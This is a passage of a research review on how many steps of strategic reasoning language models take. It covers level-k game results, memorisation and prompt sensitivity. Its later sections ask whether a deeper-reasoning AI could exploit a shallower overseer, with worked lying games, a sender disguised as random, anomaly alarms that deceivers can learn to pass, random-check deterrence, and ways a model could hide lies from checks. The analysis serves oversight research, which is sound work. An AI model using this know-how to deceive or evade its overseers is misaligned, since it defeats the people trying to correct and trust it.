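In the auction, for example, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63 percent of the time, 6 about 23 percent and 7 about 9 percent. The "correct" reply of 6 earns an average of 3.0 against this opponent, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9 because it also beats the 6s.

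The same calculation at the other depths shows that a player who maximised its average payoff would bid one too high at depths 2 to 9 and match the expected answer only at depth 10. It would be right 10 percent of the time and within one level 90 percent of the time. The models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time and within one level 77.5 to 89.5 percent. In the demand game, the payoff-maximising player would almost never match the expected answer, and the models almost never did either.

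The modified 11-20 game has less noise at most depths, but a similar problem appears at depth 10. In 64 of 80 trials, the models chose 70 instead of the expected 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default, but the opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so 50 earns an average of 68.3, while 70 earns 70 for certain.

Results at depth 1 have a further problem because level 0 means different things in the two conditions. A stated level-0 opponent always takes one particular action, such as asking for 70, but an inferred level-0 opponent's past moves are completely random. In the auction, the best reply to random bids is 10, but the expected answer is 1.

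This does not prove that the models reasoned well. In the ring, a payoff-maximising player would match the expected answer at only four of the nine depths. The models matched it more often, so they seem to have ignored the noise some of the time. But a score of 2 percent in the demand game is not evidence of shallow reasoning. It illustrates the critics' point, because the same behaviour counts as a success or a failure depending on which opponent the researcher thinks the model should have responded to.

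### Stated reasoning as evidence of depth

If actions alone are ambiguous, a model's written reasoning might help. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the reasoning and copy out the action the player expected from its opponent. Claude Opus 4.8 did not see the opponent's description, the correct depth or the player's final action. A player who expects a level-3 action and best-responds to it is reasoning at level 4, so the expected action gives a second estimate of depth.

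With stated opponents, the two estimates were almost identical at every depth, including the depths where Sonnet fell short. Sonnet therefore did not work out the right answer and then fail to act on it. The agreement is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Sarkar could compare the estimates only when the text and the action each matched a single level, and confused texts do so less often. They also did not test whether the reasoning caused the action.

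With inferred opponents, they counted how often the text described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Accuracy was higher when it did, at 40.3 percent against 19.3 for Sonnet and 21.4 against 10.4 for DeepSeek. However, these figures combine games with very different accuracies, so the gap could arise because models write such sentences more often in the easier games. Sonnet wrote them in 6 percent of trials and DeepSeek in 65.7 percent, but Sonnet was more accurate overall.

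The explanations a model gives when asked are weaker evidence. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) asked models to explain their choices in the 11-20 game. GPT-4's explanation for choosing 19 was that it disliked losses. If that were the reason, it should have requested less in the variant where every request below 20 costs the same, but its choices did not change.

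### Games that models may remember

Gao and colleagues chose the 11-20 game because models are less likely to have memorised it than the beauty contest. Arad and Rubinstein introduced the 11-20 game only in 2012, whereas the beauty contest has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades. To test for memorisation, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of both games. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions in 75 to 100 percent of attempts. Only Claude 3 Sonnet reproduced the 11-20 game instructions, in 2.9 percent of attempts.

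Gao and colleagues ran the 11-20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, between February and April 2024. All the models except GPT-3.5 mostly chose 20 or 19, which are levels 0 and 1. The most common choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, or level 3. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so Gao and colleagues suspect that those results came partly from memory.

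The difference between the games does not prove this. A model can know the rules of the beauty contest without repeating its solution, and Kader and Lee's models did not give the textbook answer of 0, though they could have remembered typical human guesses instead. Both Claude 3 models also sometimes misunderstood the 11-20 game, assuming that the bonus went to the player who asked for one more than the other, and Claude 3 Opus chose high numbers to be fair to its opponent. Both behaviors lower the fitted level whether or not the model could reason further.

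Gao and colleagues' best evidence that the measured level depends on the test comes from changing the prompt. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. When the prompt included three sample answers with explanations, the models mostly copied them. Sample answers of 18, 19 and 20 led to levels 0 to 2, while 11, 12 and 13 led to levels 7 to 9. The rules were the same each time, so most of this difference cannot reflect how deeply the models can reason.

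New games are a more direct test of memory. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, on random payoff tables for two players with opposed interests. The model had to give both players' equilibrium strategies, and an answer counted as a success if the players could gain almost nothing by deviating from it. The model had solved textbook games perfectly, but on the random tables it succeeded in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even when given credit for the best of four attempts.

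A simple rule, always choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, did far better, succeeding in 72, 74 and 28 percent of these games. Showing the model solved examples made it worse, cutting its success in the smallest games from 34 to 10 percent. Nie and colleagues infer that the model was matching the problem to a template instead of calculating.

The result is convincing for that model, but it provides little evidence about depth in larger ones. Finding an equilibrium of mixed strategies is a different task from taking a few steps of best response. The answers also had to follow a strict format, and a larger Qwen model produced valid answers only 8 percent of the time, so its score reflects formatting more than reasoning. Training also helped the small model, which solved 61 percent of games with five actions and 32 percent of games with seven after practicing on random games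 with two and three.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the labels or payoffs of two famous games, the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large. New payoffs caused more trouble than new labels. The new labels barely affected the stronger models, though Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents.

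In the altered rock-paper-scissors, a round of paper against rock is worth three points, and other wins are still worth one. This changes the equilibrium from playing each move a third of the time to playing scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each. At those frequencies, the greater risk of meeting scissors exactly offsets paper's larger win over rock. Many models still played each move close to a third of the time. An opponent who always played paper would win an average of about two thirds of a point per round against them.

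When copies of the same model each play every move a third of the time, they do not lose to each other, so nothing in those matches pushes them to change. Against predictable programs, the stronger models did adapt to the new payoffs. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models have partial strategic competence, which seems fair.

Wording can affect a language model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested this with seven economic tasks, including the beauty contest, each written in many versions with identical payoffs but different stories and styles. The researchers fitted a simple behavioural model to a language model's choices in some versions and used it to predict the choices in another. As a benchmark, they fitted the same kind of behavioural model to choices in the new version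 itself. If the wording made no difference, both fitted models should predict equally well.

The models fitted to other versions often predicted worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped on average but not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others. A depth estimated from one version of the beauty contest may therefore not predict guesses in a reworded version, at least for models like those Dong and colleagues tested, which were mostly small or from 2024.

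Some researchers reject the memory explanation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models cannot easily look up the right move in the middle of a game, so the reasoning they write must contribute to their decisions. It also finds that models have distinct playing styles. But a model that cannot recall a particular move may still recall a general strategy, such as copying the opponent's last move. Unfamiliar games give better evidence. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates them automatically, partly because models may soon master fixed games.

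### People do not keep one level either

An unstable level would count more heavily against language models if people had a stable one. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether people's levels are stable across two families of games. They used four new undercutting games and a set of two-person guessing games of the same kind that Kader and Lee later gave to language models.

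The strictest version of the level-k model requires each person to have the same level in every game. A weaker version requires only that the ranking of people stay the same, so that if Ann reasons more deeply than Bob in one game, she also does so in the next. Both versions failed when people played two families of games. People's levels in one family did not correlate with their levels in the other, and the ranking did not carry over either. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict the levels. Levels were fairly consistent across games within one family but inconsistent within the other.

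Georganas and colleagues think such a result could arise either because people do not reason by repeated best response, or because they do but change the number of steps from game to game in ways that are hard to predict. In both cases, a person's level in one game is little help in predicting what they will do in another.

A small change to a game can also produce absurd levels. In the Extreme version of the 11-20 game, the popular choice of 19 counts as level 9. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 31 players they classified as level 0 suggested 20, the number the standard model assigns to all of them. The high levels in this game probably come largely from a wrong assumption about level 0 rather than unusually deep reasoning.

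These findings weaken the view that each model has a fixed depth more than the idea of strategic depth itself. The estimates for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied widely between games, but so do estimates for people, who can certainly reason about each other. Looking for a single number for each model is probably a mistake.

### What a level can still predict

A level can be useful even if it doesn't carry over to other games. Most of the senders in Wang, Spezio and Camerer's experiment followed one level closely enough that it predicted many of their exact reports, and players were similarly consistent within one of the two families of games that Georganas and colleagues studied. How a model has lied in a game can therefore help predict how it will lie in that game again, provided that the prompt and the opponents stay similar.

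Ring 11-20 is also good evidence against the claim that models only remember. Zhang and Sarkar invented the game, and its chain of best responses jumps up and down, so a model that extended the first few steps would be wrong from level 4 on. Qwen and DeepSeek still gave the correct answer in about 86 percent of trials with stated opponents, at depths of up to nine steps. Most people take no more than three steps in the original 11-20 game. Neither memory nor simple counting explains the models' accuracy, so these models can carry out long chains of best responses.

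The prompt told the models to act as rational players and think step by step, and it stated how deeply the opponent reasoned. The result therefore measures what the models can do with clear instructions. They may use far fewer steps when the prompt doesn't mention levels of reasoning.

A high level in an unfamiliar game with distinct actions is strong evidence that a model can reason at least that far. A low level is much weaker evidence of a limit, because a model can also score low when it misreads the rules, favors fairness, is given an awkward prompt or responds sensibly to a noisy opponent.

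## Whether a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower overseer

Some language models can carry out more steps of strategic reasoning than most people take, which raises the worry that they could exploit a shallower overseer. A model that can reason one step further than an overseer can choose the report that leads the overseer to the conclusion that serves the model's goal. The overseer can't do the same to the model because it reasons fewer steps ahead.

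The argument is sound but incomplete. Extra depth helps only when the deeper player correctly judges how deeply the overseer reasons. An overseer can also protect itself without reasoning more deeply.

### Payoffs when lies come in sizes

In the graded lying game, a level-s sender reports w + s × b, and a level-r receiver subtracts r × b from the report. The receiver therefore takes the action

action = w + (s − r) × b

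Only the gap between the two players' levels of reasoning affects the losses. The receiver wants an action of w, and the sender wants w + b. If b = 0.1 and each player loses the squared distance between the action taken and its ideal action, the losses are as follows, excluding reports near the top of the scale.

| Gap (s − r) | Action | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | w − 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
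| −1 | w − 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | w | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | w + 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | w + 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | w + 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A sender one step ahead of the receiver gets exactly the action it wants. A sender two steps ahead overshoots and does no better than it would against a receiver that understands it perfectly, and a sender three steps ahead does worse. The receiver's loss keeps growing with the gap, so a model that overestimates its overseer can do a lot of damage without gaining anything.

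A receiver who is too suspicious loses as much as one who is too trusting. A level-1 receiver who meets an honest sender subtracts 0.1 from a true report and loses 0.01, which is also what a level-0 receiver loses by believing a level-1 liar.

These losses are small compared with the value of the reports. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, a receiver who ignores every report and always chooses 0.5 loses 0.083 on average. An overseer who is one or two steps behind should therefore keep using the reports. This depends on how far the players' interests diverge. With b = 0.3, a receiver who is one step behind loses 0.09, so ignoring the reports is slightly better.

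So far the sender has known the receiver's level. Suppose instead that it thinks levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. Its best choice is to exaggerate like a level-2 sender, which leaves it two steps, one step or no steps ahead. Its average loss is then 0.0067. Since it would lose 0.01 against a receiver who understood it and nothing if it knew the level, its ignorance costs it two thirds of the possible gain. In general, a sender who aims one step above the average level it expects produces these losses:

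sender's average loss = b² × variance of r

receiver's average loss = b² × (1 + variance of r)

An overseer could try to exploit this by varying its corrections unpredictably. That would reduce the sender's gain, but by the second formula, the overseer would lose more than if it had stayed predictable.

### Payoffs with only two messages

In the prize game with two boxes, even-level senders tell the truth and odd-level senders lie, while even-level receivers believe the message and odd-level receivers assume the opposite. This table gives the winner for each pair of sender and receiver levels.

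| Sender | Receiver 0 | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | receiver | sender | receiver | sender |
| Level 1 | sender | receiver | sender | receiver |
| Level 2 | receiver | sender | receiver | sender |
| Level 3 | sender | receiver | sender | receiver |

The sender wins only when its level s and the receiver's level r differ by an odd number. It wins four of the six pairings in which it is deeper than the receiver and four of the six in which it is shallower. For example, a naive sender that tells the truth beats a level-1 receiver, which is too suspicious to believe it. Depth alone gives the sender no advantage here, and a sender of any depth that cannot guess the receiver's level wins half the time.

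Being wrong hurts the overseer much more in this game. An overseer who is one step behind loses every round, although it could win half of them by opening a box at random. Unlike on the scale, acting unpredictably protects the overseer, because the players' interests are completely opposed and it has little to gain from a message that the sender chose strategically.

In both games, a sender who is exactly one step ahead gets the best possible result, and a sender who is two steps ahead does not. To exploit an overseer reliably, a model needs to know how many steps the overseer reasons and be able to reason one step further. GPT-5 seems to have worked out something like this in rock-paper-scissors, but it saw the result of every round. A model that never learns how the overseer reacted to its reports has much less evidence to work from.

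### Why a shallower player cannot model a deeper one

The overseer's side of the problem is harder. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, argue that a player who models only shallower opponents cannot correctly model a deeper one. They released an earlier version in 2024 as *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They number levels from −1, for a player who does not model others at all, so adding one to each gives the usual level.

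A level-1 receiver considers only level-0 senders, while a level-2 sender chooses its moves by simulating the level-1 receiver. To model that sender accurately, the receiver would have to model itself, including conclusions about the sender that it hasn't yet reached. Adding a level doesn't solve this, because a level-2 receiver has the same problem with a level-3 sender.

This limit applies to simulating a deeper player. It doesn't prevent anyone from knowing that deeper players exist or noticing that an opponent is behaving strangely.

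The published version also sets four conditions for deception. The deceiver must expect to earn at least as much as it would from any other strategy. The victim must come to think a false description of the deceiver is more likely than the true one. That false belief must make the victim act against its own interests. Finally, the deceiver must reason more deeply than the victim. This last condition makes the advantage of depth part of the definition, which excludes the rational receivers in Crawford's model, who can fall for an ordinary lie because most senders are honest. The theory explains one way deception can work, but leaves open how much of deception requires a deeper liar.

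### A sender that pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of 0.1. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. The players are programmed agents that calculate probabilities and plan ahead, not language models.

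The level-1 receiver believes it faces one of three level-0 senders. One makes random offers, with all 11 possible amounts equally likely. The other two are selfish, and one will keep at least 0.1 for itself while the other will keep at least 0.5. A selfish sender opens with an offer near zero. If the receiver refuses, the sender considers only higher offers from then on.

The receiver can make a selfish sender raise its offers by refusing low ones until the sender will go no higher, and it did so in the simulations. Refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the best policy with that sender is to accept every offer.

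A level-2 sender can work all this out by simulating the receiver. It earns most if the receiver mistakes it for the random sender, because the receiver will then accept low offers. (The numbering of the lying games would call this pair a level-1 sender and a level-0 receiver, but the gap is one step either way.)

The level-2 sender begins with a fairly high offer. If a selfish level-0 sender would open with that amount only one time in 200, and a random sender does so one time in 11, this offer raises the odds that the sender is random rather than selfish by a factor of about 18. The level-2 sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is exactly as likely to produce a high offer followed by 11 low ones as any other particular sequence, though a person might find the change suspicious. In the simulations, the receiver continued to believe the sender was random through all 12 rounds.

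On average, the sender kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected when the sender's minimum was 0.1, and 70 percent more when it was 0.5. The receiver's expectation already rested on a false belief, so these percentages do not measure how much the sender gained from its disguise. Measuring that gain would require a comparison with the same sender playing openly.

The disguise works only if the receiver believes the sender might be random. Alon and colleagues reply that the sender could otherwise imitate another type, as long as the receiver treats that type more generously than it would treat the real sender. An overseer who gives the benefit of the doubt to any recognisable group, such as careless but honest models, can be exploited in a similar way.

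### An alarm for opponents that do not fit

Alon and colleagues' defence lets the receiver detect that something is wrong without working out what the sender is doing. They compare the sender to a parasite that looks like an ant so it can steal food from a colony. The guards may not recognise the parasite, but they can notice that it eats and never works.

After every round, the receiver runs two tests on each type of sender it can imagine. In one, it checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real sequence fails if it shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones. A sender that claims to be random but keeps offering 0.1 will eventually fail.

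In the other test, the receiver simulates how much it should have earned by now from each type of sender and checks whether its actual total falls within a normal range. A sender that varies its offers enough to look random but keeps them all low can pass the first test but should fail this one.

A type that fails either test is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the receiver concludes that its model doesn't cover its opponent and stops trying to predict it. In a game of pure conflict, it then chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the ultimatum game, where both sides can gain, it refuses all further offers, so neither player gains anything more.

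Refusing everything hurts the receiver too, but the threat can deter the sender before the receiver has to carry it out. The level-2 sender can simulate the receiver, including its alarm, and foresee the punishment, so the sender's greater depth helps the receiver here. A sender who reasoned less carefully might trigger the alarm by mistake and cost both players the rest of the money.

Under the defence, the deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and let the receiver earn a believable total. In one setting that Alon and colleagues report, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. If the sender had been keeping nine tenths of the money, a 40 percent fall would reduce that ratio from 9 to about 5.

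The sender that insisted on at least 0.5 often preferred not to play, because imitating a random sender convincingly reduced its earnings too much. The sender with the lower minimum kept up the imitation for as long as this was profitable, then triggered the alarm and ended the interaction. The defence reduced the sender's gain in both cases, but it did not always help the receiver. Even when the money was divided more fairly, there could be so much less of it that the receiver ended up worse off, and under some settings the receiver's earnings fell by more than half.

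Alon and colleagues also acknowledge that the deceiver can learn to satisfy the tests. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The defence makes deception harder, but the sender never reveals its true type.

### The cost of false alarms

The alarm can also go off when the sender really is random. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver who accepts everything can expect 6 units over 12 rounds. If a false alarm goes off after the fourth round and the receiver refuses the remaining eight offers, it can expect to lose 4 of those units. The punishment also achieves nothing, because a random sender doesn't respond to it.

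Alon and colleagues varied the strictness of both tests and found that strict settings caused this problem. It could be serious under the published algorithm. With the money test set to 0.3, the receiver accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its simulations. A truly random sender has about a 60 percent chance of falling outside that range in any round, and one failure rules it out permanently. The 40 percent reduction in inequality was also obtained with this setting. However, elsewhere the paper describes small values as strict, which contradicts the algorithm, so the general trade-off is more reliable than the result for any single value.

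The alarm's value depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose the alarm raises the receiver's income from a deceptive sender from 0.1 to 0.3 a round, but false alarms reduce the receiver's income from a random sender from 0.5 to 0.3. The alarm then increases average income only if more than half of all senders are deceptive. An overseer of mostly honest models would need a much more accurate alarm, or a milder response than refusing everything. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a graduated response.

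The alarm can also go off for other harmless reasons, such as the receiver having a poor model of an honest opponent. An opponent who is more generous than expected can trigger it, because the money test rejects totals that are too high as well as too low. An opponent who is shallower than the receiver assumes can also trigger it, because a level-k player in this framework models only opponents exactly one level below. For this last problem, Alon and colleagues suggest letting the receiver consider all lower levels, as in Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy.

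They also propose using a similar alarm to detect when a language model's output differs from what one would expect given the context, but they have not tested this. It would be considerably harder than in the ultimatum game, where the receiver knows all three possible types and exactly how each behaves.

### A bluff that a deeper player turns around

A second game shows the risk a sender takes by bluffing. It uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random. The row player may learn which one, but the column player never does. They play 12 rounds and see each other's moves, but they don't see their earnings until the end. The tables list the row player's winnings, which equal the column player's losses.

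| Row player's choice | Table 1: left | Table 1: middle | Table 1: right | Table 2: left | Table 2: middle | Table 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the true table is Table 1. A level-0 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. On that assumption, top earns an average of 2 and bottom 0.67, so the row player plays top. In Table 2 it would play bottom for the same reason. A level-1 column player can therefore tell which table is true from the row player's move. When it sees top, it infers Table 1 and plays middle, and neither player wins anything.

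A level-2 row player exploits this inference. It starts by playing bottom, so the column player concludes that the table must be Table 2 and chooses left, which is safe in Table 2 but gives the row player 4 points in Table 1. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the row player finished 7 points ahead on average, close to the 8-point difference that one successful bluff creates.

A level-3 column player recognises the bluff and plays right, so a row player who has chosen bottom loses 2 points. Because the level-2 row player expects a level-1 opponent, it can explain this move only as random error, and it keeps bluffing and losing.

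The alarm helps here too. A row player with the alarm notices that the column player isn't behaving like a level-1 opponent and switches to the row with the better worst case. In Table 1 this is top, which can't lose, whereas bottom can lose 2. The row player is then playing honestly again, the column player replies with middle, and both get nothing. In this game, the cautious response also removes the column player's uncertainty about the table, which ends both the bluff and its exploitation.

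### Diminishing returns to depth

If a deeper opponent can defeat a bluff, the obvious remedy is a deeper overseer. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured how much each extra step of reasoning helps programmed agents. The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-action versions of it, and a bidding game. In the bidding game, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5, uses each token once, and wins a round by playing the higher number.

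Their simplest agents, of order zero, learn the opponent's habits and choose the best reply. That is already one step of reasoning, so order k corresponds to level k + 1. A first-order agent also puts itself in the opponent's place to predict what a zero-order opponent would do. A second-order agent also predicts what a first-order opponent would do, and so on.

These agents do not always reason as deeply as they can. Each keeps a confidence score for every order above zero that it can use. An order's score rises when it correctly predicts the opponent's move and no lower order above zero does, and falls when its prediction is wrong. With a learning speed of 0.6, for example, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.8 or falls to 0.2. An agent can therefore act as if it were shallower when a lower order predicts the opponent better.

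First-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones in most conditions. Third-order agents only just outperformed second-order ones, and fourth-order agents had almost no advantage over third-order ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent that learned faster usually won at these higher orders.

The bidding game produced the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, second-order agents scored 0.13 less on average against first-order opponents than first-order agents did against zero-order ones. Third-order agents scored above 0.1 only when their second-order opponent did not learn at all. De Weerd and colleagues based each comparison on 6.5 million simulated games, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

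The deeper agent has trouble exploiting the shallower one because the shallower one keeps changing its strategy as its predictions fail or succeed. Suppose a third-order agent plays a second-order one. Both start with simple strategies and become more sophisticated as their predictions succeed. When the third-order agent begins to play like a second-order one, its opponent can no longer predict it, loses confidence in its deeper reasoning and falls back to simple play. The third-order agent then simplifies its own play to exploit this, but its opponent can predict this simpler play and becomes more sophisticated again.

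An agent two or more orders deeper than its opponent scored about as well as one that was a single order deeper. In the graded lying game, an agent two orders deeper would have overshot its opponent, but these agents can move down to the level that works. Depth helps such an agent by giving it more levels to choose from, though most of the useful ones are low.

An overseer that can reason two or three steps deep may therefore be harder to exploit than the argument from logic suggests, provided it notices when its predictions fail. The simulated agents were well placed to notice, because they played at least 20 games in a row against the same opponent and saw every move. An overseer that never finds out whether a report was true has no evidence to correct its beliefs, and might stay at the wrong level indefinitely.

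Alon (2026), summarising related research in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, also reports that excessive depth leads to a kind of paranoia, in which a player reads too much into the behaviour of others. An overseer that always expects a clever liar will misjudge honest models, just as the suspicious receiver in the graded game subtracts from true reports.

### Checks at random

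De Weerd and colleagues point out that in all four of their games, a player can guarantee an average score of zero against any opponent by choosing at random. A deeper opponent gains nothing from simulating such a player, because the simulation reveals only the probabilities. But the random player can't exploit anyone else's mistakes, and in programming competitions for rock-paper-scissors, the random strategy achieves only an average score.

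An overseer can use the same idea by checking some reports at random. Suppose an agent earns 1 by cheating if nobody checks, loses 4 if a check catches it, and gets 0 by complying. If the overseer checks a fraction p of the time, cheating earns an average of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

The expected gain from cheating is positive when p is below 0.2 and negative when it is above. When p is 0.25, the agent loses an average of 0.25 each time it cheats. The calculation does not include the agent's depth or its beliefs about the overseer's reasoning, so an agent that takes ten steps of reasoning and knows the checking rule exactly faces the same average loss as one that takes a single step.

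The overseer has to commit in advance to how often it checks. If it instead best-responds to what it expects in each case, it never checks an agent it expects to comply, and a deeper agent that anticipates this can cheat every time. A fixed probability of checking leaves the agent no predictable reaction to exploit.

Commitment can also be cheaper. In the earlier tax example, where the gain and the penalty have the same ratio, the inspector loses an average of 5 per taxpayer in the randomised equilibrium. If the inspector instead commits to checking 25 percent of the time, the taxpayer complies and the inspector pays an average of 1.25, a quarter of the price of a check. But every check then finds nothing, so the inspector will always be tempted to save money by stopping.

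The agent must also be unable to predict which reports will be checked. Suppose half of all reports are short, and the overseer checks 45 percent of the long ones but only 5 percent of the short ones. The overall rate is 25 percent, but cheating on a short report still earns 0.75 on average. De Weerd and colleagues cite experiments in which people were poor at producing random sequences, so an overseer should select reports with a random number generator.

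All of this assumes the overseer knows the payoffs. If a single successful lie gains 16 and the penalty is 4, the required rate rises from 20 to 80 percent. An overseer that sets its rate for ordinary cases may therefore deter routine cheating but still let the agent wait for an unusually valuable opportunity.

The penalties must also be real. If the penalty for being caught is only 1 instead of 4, the overseer has to check more than half the time, and if there is no penalty, it has to check everything to remove the agent's gain. It isn't obvious what counts as a penalty for a language model. Retraining it or taking it off a task would deter it only if the prospect affected its behavior beforehand.

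Finally, the checks must be reliable. If a check detects cheating with probability d, the gain from cheating is g and the penalty is L, the overseer needs

p > g ÷ [d × (g + L)]

In the original example, if a check catches cheating half the time, the overseer must check 40 percent of reports to deter it. If checks catch cheating 20 percent of the time or less, even checking every report does not make cheating unprofitable. False accusations weaken the deterrent further, because they penalise the agent even when it complies.

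This last assumption can fail if a deeper model is better at hiding its lies from the check. Then d falls as the model's depth increases, and a rate that deters a simple cheat may not deter a sophisticated one. Rerunning a calculation or comparing a report with the original records avoids much of this problem, because the result does not depend on how well the overseer understands the model's strategy. The problem remains if the overseer asks the model to explain itself and judges whether the answer sounds honest, because the overseer must again interpret a strategic message.

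## How many steps language models take when they lie

An overseer has reason to fear a model's deeper strategic reasoning only if the model uses it when lying. Some models can work through nine steps of best response in an unfamiliar number game, but this ability may not carry over to lying, because training may discourage lies and because the most profitable lie depends on what the listener will believe. The most direct evidence comes from the graded lying game, in which senders at each level of reasoning give a different report.

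### Eight models as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's version of this game. Each prompt contained the true state, a number between 0 and 1, and the bias b, which was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The sender's loss was the squared distance between the receiver's action and the sum of the state and b. The model then wrote one short message, without an explanation.

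The experiment tested four standard models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters) and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3). At each bias, every model saw the same 200 states under three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Including some additional tests, the experiment produced 39,569 messages. Llama broke the format rules so often that the researchers left it out of the pooled results.

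The receiver was a statistical program, called the decoder, rather than a language model or a person. It learned from the collected messages which states usually led to which reports, and chose its action accordingly.

The models mostly added the bias to the state and reported the sum. When the bias was 0, they all reported the state exactly. When it was 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A third of those reports were made under the honesty prompt, so nearly all reports under that prompt must have included the bias too.

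Hasani Balyani and colleagues also measured how much information the messages carried. They divided the states into 20 equal ranges and calculated how much the decoder's action reduced uncertainty about which range contained the true state. Scores run from 0, if the action removed none of the uncertainty, to 1, if it removed all of it. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the most informative equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only an interval that contains the state.

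| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

Like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, the models revealed more information than equilibrium predicts, about four and a half times as much at the largest bias. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference to their score for information revealed. But an honest report and a constant exaggeration get the same score, because a decoder that knows the size of the exaggeration can subtract it.

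For the same reason, the score should have stayed near 1 if every report had been exactly the state plus the bias. It fell to 0.815, so some reports departed from this rule or the decoder read them imperfectly. Part of the fall may come from states near the top of the scale. With a bias of 0.12, the state plus the bias exceeds 1 for the highest 12 percent of states, and a model that caps its reports at 1 would report 1 for all of them.

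### A level-1 report without a level-1 belief

These reports fit level 1 on the ladder of exaggeration. If the state is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12, a level-0 sender reports 0.40, a level-1 sender reports 0.52 and a level-2 sender reports 0.64. The models typically reported 0.52 in such a case. Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the pattern linear exaggeration and do not assign the models a level, so level 1 is only one reading of their data.

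A true level-1 sender exaggerates because it expects the receiver to believe the report. The models may not have expected this. The prompt contained both the state and the bias, which add up to the action the sender wants, so a model could have reported their sum without considering how the receiver would interpret it.

The payoffs do not settle the matter, because the decoder undid any regular exaggeration, so every level earned the same. When reports are regularly 0.12 too high, the decoder learns to subtract 0.12. In the example, it would choose 0.40 whether the sender regularly added 0, 0.12 or 0.24, and the sender would lose 0.12², or 0.0144, each time. Against a receiver who believed every report, the sender would have lost nothing by reporting 0.52 and 0.0144 by reporting either 0.40 or 0.64. The models received no feedback that could have taught them that the levels earned the same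 against the decoder.

Against the decoder, the sender also did better by revealing the exact state than by playing the equilibrium. With a bias of 0.12, a sender playing the equilibrium reveals only whether the state is below or above 0.26, and loses 0.0496 on average. That is more than three times the loss from revealing the exact state, because the decoder has to guess the midpoint of a wide interval and its errors hurt the sender as well as the receiver.

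The reports provide some evidence against deeper play. A sender that expected the receiver to subtract the bias would have added it twice, but senders did not usually do this at any bias. This evidence does not apply to a model that foresaw how the decoder works, since it would have had no reason to prefer one constant exaggeration to another.

### Ability to find the equilibrium, and use of it

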